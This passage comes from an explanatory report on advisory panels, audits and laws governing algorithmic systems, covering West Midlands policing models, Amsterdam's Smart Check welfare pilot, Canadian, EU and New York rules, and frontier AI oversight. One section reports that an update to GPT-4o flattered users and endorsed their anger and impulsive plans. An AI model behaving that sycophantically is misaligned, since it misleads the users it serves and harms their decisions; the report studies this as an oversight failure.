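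The committee also changed a model that estimates how likely a known offender is to commit a seriously harmful crime in the next two years. The laboratory had planned to include stop-and-search records. Because the police stop some groups disproportionately often, a search that found nothing may reflect the officers' choices more than the behaviour of the person searched. After the committee objected, the laboratory removed searches without a positive result. A police interviewee said that the model worked just as well without them. If so, the police gave up very little by following the advice, and the case is only weak evidence of the committee's influence.

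One member recalled advising the laboratory to leave out records about people whom the police suspected but had not charged, and it did so at first. In November 2022, an internal evaluation recommended adding them, because the officers who manage offenders already used such information. The committee was uneasy, and some members worried about the presumption of innocence and about how many more people the program would flag as high risk. The committee and the laboratory were still discussing the matter in 2024. Advisers may have to persuade developers of the same point each time a model is rebuilt.

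The table shows how the police responded to some of the requests.

| Request from the committee or one of its members | Response |
|---|---|
| Do better than 54 percent on predicting violence | Shelved the project, partly for this reason |
| Remove searches that found nothing | Removed them |
| Leave out people who are only suspects | Left them out, then proposed adding them |
| Promise that immigration authorities will not receive data on victims of modern slavery | Declined to guarantee it |
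| Get legal advice from outside the police | Declined, citing a lack of precedent |
| Report errors as numbers of people | Offered to do so |

No public document records whether the police followed the committee's advice on each project, so an outsider can't calculate how often they did. Committee members disagree about how much the advice helped. One thought the committee had improved almost everything it considered. Another said the laboratory revised its projects without understanding the objections. A third hoped the advice made a difference but couldn't see whether it did.

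### Why 54 percent drew objections and 38 percent did not

In November 2022, the committee received an evaluation of the offender model. The model classified 92 percent of cases correctly. It flagged 75 percent of the offenders who went on to cause serious harm and cleared 93 percent of the rest. Its precision was only 0.38, so most of the people it flagged did not go on to cause serious harm. Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in precision in the minutes of that meeting or any later one, although the minutes are not a word-for-word record.

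Together, these rates imply that about 54 of every 1,000 offenders went on to cause serious harm. The model would flag 41 of them, along with 66 offenders who did not. A program that flagged nobody would be right about all 946 who did not, so its accuracy would be about 0.95, higher than the model's. Accuracy, the most reassuring of the four figures, was therefore almost no help in judging whether the model was useful.

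The committee may have reacted differently to the two programs because of how the numbers were presented. Members heard the 54 percent as a claim about a named person the police might visit, but they were given the 0.38 alongside three other decimals, including a 0.92. There are also more charitable explanations. According to the same evaluation, offender managers made little use of the prediction, and early results from a rebuilt model showed much better precision.

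The committee had recommended a remedy two years earlier, asking every project to state, for a population of a given size, how many people the program would identify, how many of those it would identify wrongly, and how many it would miss. An exchange in the papers of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner shows why the committee gave this advice. A member took a figure of about 60 percent for a modern-slavery program to mean that the program would correctly identify 60 of every 100 cases and miss a considerable number. The project team replied that 60.6 percent was the program's recall, the share of true cases it found, and that it failed to identify 17.02 percent.

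The figures of 60.6 percent and 17.02 percent can't be shares of the same total, because a program that finds 60.6 percent of the true cases misses 39.4 percent. Either the 17.02 percent was a share of something else or the team mislabelled one of the numbers. If the team had written down how many people each percentage referred to, a member with no training in statistics could have noticed that the figures did not add up.

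A technically correct answer can also fail to inform a panel. The offender model used software that sorts the words in police records into topics. When the committee asked about the topics in April 2019, the laboratory supplied a list of the model's inputs, including thirteen with labels like "topic1_max_value". Members could not tell from a label like this whether topic 1 was about knives, alcohol or unpaid fines.

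### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. In the autumn of 2021, city employees showed the council a plan for Smart Check, a program that would score every welfare application and select applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. An investigation could also delay an applicant's payments. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

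The city wanted to use Smart Check to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the applications investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The finished version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

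The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. After two more meetings, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

The city's account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only a few applications were irregular. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

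The city followed some of this advice, removing age and other variables, but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said that the whole council would never have supported Smart Check and that there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about the emotion, but neither that nor the three approvals resolved the objection about proportion, because a program can comply with privacy law and still burden thousands of honest applicants more than the errors it finds would justify.

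### Choosing a measure of fairness

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city tested its first model on recent applications. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Journalists also ran their own tests with the city's help, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in several ways.

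| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 26% | 44% |

The flag rates are high because about half of these test cases merited investigation. Whether the model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. They were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. If two groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, a correction that improves one of these measures will worsen another.

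The city chose the second row because it wanted all groups to bear an equal share of needless investigations. This was a decision about values, and people who had been through such investigations could have helped make it without knowing any programming.

To equalise that row, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had merited investigation, and more weight to those in which a Western applicant had. They did the reverse for applicants who had not merited investigation. The program therefore learned a weaker connection between signs common among migrants and errors in an application. In the next test, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags.

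The change also made full-time parents even more likely than other people to be flagged wrongly, a disparity the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of this kind of problem, writing that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes, worse off than others.

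The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual. They made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. By early 2023, Smart Check looked better than the caseworkers. An internal test had shown a 20 percent improvement in accuracy, and according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

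### The live pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the program in 2023. The program flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to merit investigation than those caseworkers had flagged. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants were more likely than foreigners, the reverse of the first test.

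The program produced the extra flags because more than half of its training cases had merited investigation, while the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A score that justified suspicion among the training cases was therefore too low to justify it among ordinary applicants. The same base-rate problem would have filled the imaginary benefits office's list with wrong names. Lighthouse Reports considers the problem easy to fix by raising the score at which the program flags someone.

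The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the program wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. Even if the program treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. If the rates were twice as high, at 20 and 24.4 percent, a gap at least as large as the one between them would occur about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but is too small to rule out a moderate one, which the city needed to do.

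According to a more favorable account from Openresearch.amsterdam, the program appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but it was unclear whether it was biased. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports points out that the program replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with its results.

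In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to give up the program. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He told the city council afterwards that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

### The case for the pilot

Smart Check's defenders can argue that the city acted as a careful government should. Unlike the officials behind Robodebt, it measured the results of its pilot before a full launch, let journalists examine them, and stopped when they were bad. De Koning wanted another twelve months to improve Smart Check, which was defensible because at least one of its faults was easy to repair.

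The defenders are also right that stopping the program did not end discrimination. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that returning to the old process was also a decision. The city has promised a report on its employees' biases but has postponed it several times. If the city had followed the Participation Council's advice in March 2022, it might never have measured those biases.

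This is a good defence of testing before a full launch, but a weaker one of testing on live applications after the council had objected, because the pilot wrongly flagged real people. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, also asked what else the money could have bought, such as staff to contact residents in person. The pilot did not test such alternatives, since it compared the program only with the existing way of choosing whom to investigate.

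### What the Participation Council foresaw

The council warned of discrimination two months before the city's first test found it. But the council's example was year of birth, while the test showed bias by nationality and sex, and nobody predicted that the bias would later change direction. The general warning was also fairly safe, because a year earlier the Dutch government had resigned over false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, in a scandal that involved an algorithm. The early warnings about Robodebt were much more precise.

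The council also thought that Smart Check would add little value. The pilot supported this, but partly because the cut-off was badly chosen, a problem the council had not identified. None of the council's three recorded objections predicted that the program would lead to more people being investigated instead of fewer.

A pilot could not settle the panel's objection about proportion, because even a flawless program would have processed every applicant's data to find a small minority of wrongdoers. The problem with democratic control was already visible. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and IJmker felt that officials were informing the councillors rather than asking them. Politicians may reasonably overrule objections like these, but they have to do it by argument, because no bias test will settle them.

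Some evidence suggests that people who don't receive benefits would be poor substitutes for recipients on such a panel. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between a slow decision on benefits by a person and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept AI, and other people overestimated the recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The surveys measured preferences, so they don't show that recipients are better at predicting faults.

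In January 2024, the city council abolished the Participation Council, on a proposal made about two weeks after the Smart Check pilot ended. In the published decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cited an evaluation that had found the arrangement was not working properly, and promised a replacement. In the meantime, the city would consult organisations that represent recipients, though no regulation would prescribe how. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is not evidence of retaliation.

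### Two companies that went ahead

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

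The testers' complaint was vague, which made it easy to discount when a statistic looked favourable. But the statistic was a poor way to detect flattery, since people often like being flattered. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so the testers' unease was the best evidence it had. The company later promised to let such impressions block a launch even when the measurements look good. That would give testers more than an advisory role, although OpenAI would still decide when their doubts were serious enough.

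Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In spring 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project within days of the announcement.

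The board had the same formal powers in 2019 and 2022, so its earlier success was poor evidence of how Axon would treat advice it did not want. The resignations probably drew more attention than the vote had and, along with wider public criticism, may have contributed to the pause. But members could resign only once, and their departure left Axon without most of the people who knew its plans well enough to object to the next one.

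### What gave advice force

Advice was easiest to follow when it came early. The West Midlands committee saw the offender model while the laboratory was still choosing its data, so removing some records was a small job. Other British forces often consult their panels only after investing much time and money, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022). Amsterdam had been designing Smart Check for about two years before the Participation Council saw it. Early advice is still easy to ignore, as in Amsterdam, where the council's letter reached the city about a year before the pilot.

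Advisers also needed to know what people would do with a program's output. In July 2021, the West Midlands committee complained that it could hardly judge a model's ethical effects without knowing how the force would use it. The laboratory's staff often couldn't explain this, because they had no control over how the force used the model. One police interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that the committee should spend less time on data science and question the officers who wanted the product. An officer could say whether a flag leads to an offer of help or a police visit at dawn, and could be asked to report back a year later on what had happened. The committee had no clear procedure for bringing projects back after launch.

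When officials must answer objections, the objections are less likely to be lost before they reach the decision-maker, as the legal warnings about Robodebt were. In 2020, a member of the West Midlands committee wanted any ethical framework for police data projects to have "teeth", meaning a commitment to respond openly to recommendations. In their written replies that year, the police did not change their position on outside legal advice, but they gave a reason that anyone can read and judge, which was that they knew of no precedent. A duty to respond would be more useful if the police also had to record later whether they had kept the promises in their replies.

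The committee had no formal power to delay a project, but it seems to have gained some in practice. One police interviewee complained that finished programs sat unused because staff were waiting for permission, although the decision belonged to the chief constable. A member of the laboratory recalled telling colleagues that the laboratory would not defend a proposal before the committee as they had worded it. Officers who wanted a program therefore had a reason to improve the proposal before any committee member read it. Counting how many recommendations were followed would not capture either effect.

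Stanford's ethics panel had more power because researchers received no money until it had finished its review. But delay can do harm if a program would have protected people, and members of an advisory panel don't answer to voters. As a compromise, a panel could delay a release for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, unless the responsible official publishes a reply to its objections sooner. The official could still go ahead, but would have to explain why before anyone was committed to the launch.

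Even a delay and a written reply might not have stopped Smart Check in 2022, because the city could have answered that it would test for bias and stop if it found any. Groot Wassink ended the program after the pilot produced results he could not defend. The West Midlands police also gave up their violence predictor when they faced a poor score and a broken program as well as the committee's disapproval. Panels without a veto may do best when they ask for a particular test and get the organisation to agree in advance which result would end the project. This would not have satisfied the Participation Council, because no test could answer its main objection.

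Police forces are still creating such panels. Elworthy (November 2026) reported in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that independent experts would examine how Cambridgeshire police use AI, amid concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust. If the force publishes each recommendation with its reply and the outcome, outsiders could calculate how often it takes the advice, which they still can't do for the West Midlands.

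## Surveys of what rules require and what organisations do

The panels in the West Midlands and Cambridgeshire exist because someone in authority chose to have them. A law can require a review that an organisation would rather avoid, and can specify who does it and what happens if the reviewers object. Many laws on automated decisions instead require oversight of individual outputs while a system is in use.

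Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores that American courts and child-welfare staff use. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the machine's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term precisely.

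Green first finds that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they often choose the wrong cases. Police in London believed a face-recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden a risk score's advice to release a defendant, and in several places they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

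Green's second finding is that requiring human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green adds that even perfect oversight would not fix a fault in a tool's purpose. For example, people who object to police face recognition because it extends surveillance would have more reason to object if it worked better.

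A large body of research supports the first finding, though there are exceptions. For example, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The second finding is harder to test, because a survey of policies can't show how many agencies would have dropped a faulty tool if they couldn't promise oversight.

### Approval before adoption

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far tests support the algorithm. If staff are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that they can do so, starting with laboratory experiments on lay people and then on the staff.

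In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written case. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests something like the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its decision. That would be a weaker check, because the agency makes the final decision.

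Green concedes that public participation in such decisions "remains an open challenge". The public also includes many people whom the decisions do not affect. Most voters do not receive benefits, and in the surveys described by the Max Planck Society, people without benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI. A council could approve a welfare scoring system by a large majority and still impose it on a minority with good reasons to object.

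The elected body would also have to rely on the agency's description. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt, but its members had not been told about the income averaging. Publishing the justification would help because outsiders could compare it with what they know, but they can't easily notice what an agency has left out.

Approval also takes time, and the procedure that stays in place meanwhile may be worse than the algorithm. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 30 people a month and a good program would reduce this to 20. A six-month approval process then causes 60 needless investigations. But the imaginary scorer with 679 wrong flags a year would cause 319 more needless investigations a year than the caseworkers do. Suppose reviewers catch every program that bad, and each would otherwise have run for a year. The process then prevents more needless investigations than it causes if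 more than about one proposal in six is that bad. Green also points out that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its old procedure in other ways.

### Canada, American banks and the EU

Existing rules contain parts of Green's proposal, but they differ in how much power they give to reviewers.

| Rule | Who reviews | Independence | Do they examine the idea? | Publication | Can the review stop a release? |
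|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Experts chosen by the department | Outside experts preferred, but the department may pay them | Partly, including ethics and legal authority | Review or summary before launch | Not by itself; senior officials must approve high-impact systems |
| US bank guidance | Specialists employed or hired by the bank | Separate from the model's developers | Yes, against the bank's own aims | Not required | Yes, if the bank acts on it |
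| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The developer, and sometimes the user | Little or none | Partly, in an assessment of rights | Summary from public bodies | No prior approval; regulators can act later |
| New York City's hiring law | An auditor hired by the employer | No financial interest in the employer or the result | No | Summary on the employer's website | No, however bad the result |

Canada comes closest to requiring both a technical and a conceptual review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete a questionnaire about a planned system before launch. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I systems, which have little or no impact, need no peer review. Systems at levels II and III need review by at least one expert, and those at level IV need review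 by at least two.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It recommends experts from outside the department, with technical and ethical knowledge, and advises departments to include people from affected groups where possible. Reviewers check the questionnaire, the data and the model, and confirm that the department has verified its legal authority to collect personal information. They may also receive the source code and the department's reasons for automating the decision. Such a review could catch several of the welfare scorer's faults.

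The department can reject the experts' recommendations if it replies with a reason, and the guide only encourages it to publish the reply. A department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at level IV. At both levels, a person must also make the final decision in each case, which is the kind of safeguard Green found unreliable.

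The department fills in the questionnaire itself, which creates a loophole. Reviewers are supposed to correct a wrong impact level, but they never see a system wrongly placed at level I. Checking a random sample of level I systems would be an inexpensive remedy.

Canada has already fixed some gaps in its rules. In a consultation on an earlier version of the directive, the Government of Canada noted that departments did not have to publish anything about their peer reviews, and that the rule was unclear about when a review had to be finished. Departments also did not have to explain why a programme needed AI. They must now publish the review or a plain summary before launch, normally on a single government website. Outsiders can therefore count the reviews, but to calculate a compliance rate they would also need to know how many systems departments use at each level.

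American bank supervisors go further in examining the idea behind a model, but only for some kinds of model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A test designed for a credit-risk formula may not suit a chatbot, but novelty is also a reason for more review. Banks can still apply the old test of conceptual soundness to a chatbot that advises borrowers, although the supervisors do not ask them to.

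The EU AI Act leaves most checks before launch to the organisations that build and use the systems. For most uses classed as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits, the developer declares that the system meets the requirements. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do.

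Public bodies, and companies in a few fields such as credit scoring, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to describe who will be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do about it. This is a conceptual review, but the organisation carries it out itself. It must notify a regulator of the result but doesn't need its approval.

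A few purposes are banned outright, including some forms of social scoring, whatever an assessment finds. A coalition of 62 civil society organisations had asked for red lines around predictive policing and several other uses. According to Green, the European Commission's 2021 proposal allowed most of these and labelled them high-risk.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties on these high-risk uses were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the duties would be only four months old, too new for a useful study of compliance.

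### How employers responded to New York's law

New York City law prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool without a bias audit and notices to applicants, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023. An independent auditor must have completed the audit within the past year.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 22.5 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

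The audit also doesn't test whether the tool identifies people who would be good at the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would do very well, because it would select every group at about the same rate. The law therefore requires a narrow technical audit and no conceptual review.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

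The students found audits posted by 14 of the 267 employers, about 5 percent, but the compliance rate is unknown because it is unclear how many of the employers the law covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one be covered. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Based on the audits found, compliance could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if the law applied to all 267 employers, to 100 percent, if it applied only to the 14 that posted audits. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

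The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff. Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply.

Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a low ratio could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. Auditors told interviewers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Published audits are therefore probably more favourable than unpublished ones.

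### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but the law may not cover all of it.

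Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study by Wright and colleagues found a much lower rate, 9 of 386 (2.3 percent), but it counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all 14 combinations of them has 23 ratios. If 2.3 percent of all ratios were low and these were distributed at random, about 42 percent of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

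Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, auditors did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 applicants known to be women and 50 percent of men, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.53 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 150 women advanced) and rise to 1.2 if it advanced them all (90 of 150).

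Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to a single group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. An employer that reports a ratio just above 0.8 may therefore not know whether the true ratio is below it.

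Three quarters of the reports used records from tools already in use, sometimes pooled from several employers. Such an audit could come before one employer's first use of a tool, but not before every employer's. Another 16 percent used test data, which in some audits were random scores for invented applicants. Those audits could show almost nothing about how the tool treats real people, because random scores favour nobody.

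The yearly follow-up was also patchy. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have posted a new audit that the researchers missed because the city keeps no central collection. Canada's single website avoids this problem at little cost.

### How the city enforced its law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations.

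This work required the department to compare published documents with a list of legal requirements, not to read code. The department already had a formal workbook for this, but the Comptroller found that staff had not used it or consulted the city's own technology office.

Enforcement depended on complaints, but few may have reached the department. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. A rejected applicant may also not know that a tool scored her, so a low number of complaints was not good evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

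The city has a similar problem with its own systems. A separate state audit criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show how many tools are still unreported.

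### Frontier AI companies

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, face weaker rules in the United States. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a 30-day period in which developers may give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary and the government can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

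In September, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this agreement was also voluntary. It had no deadlines at first. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire outside auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls.

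Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a new model before its auditor has reported on anything.

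Existing standards could help define the auditors' task more clearly. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. Outside evaluators use it to show that they had enough independence, access and openness to do their work. It covers access to the AI system, data and documents, but doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the staff. An evaluator could therefore satisfy AEF-1 and still be unable to find a fault like the hidden function in New York's DNA software, unless it showed up in tests.

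Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels, from limited to very high. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for at least several months and could interview staff. They would examine a company's governance and security as well as its systems. This is the broadest audit Bodkin and colleagues found in earlier proposals. Unlike a comprehension audit, it does not test whether staff understand their own work.

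Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors who award the certificate check that a company has management processes in place, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

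Much depends on whether the developer or the government has to act first. If a developer needs the government's approval to release a model, the government is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have made the government a switch. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Requiring approval can delay a safe model while officials deliberate. If the government has to prove the risk instead, it may act too late when officials need months to gather evidence.

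All these schemes for frontier companies deal mainly with technical danger and how companies manage it. This focus is reasonable because a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a reviewer to judge. The same model might help a doctor write letters and a benefits office choose whom to investigate, and only someone who examines the office's plan can say whether the investigations are lawful. But developers decide some purposes themselves, as Meta did when it wrote rules for chatbots' conversations with children. An auditor hired to test technical controls could confirm that they all work without ever reading those rules.
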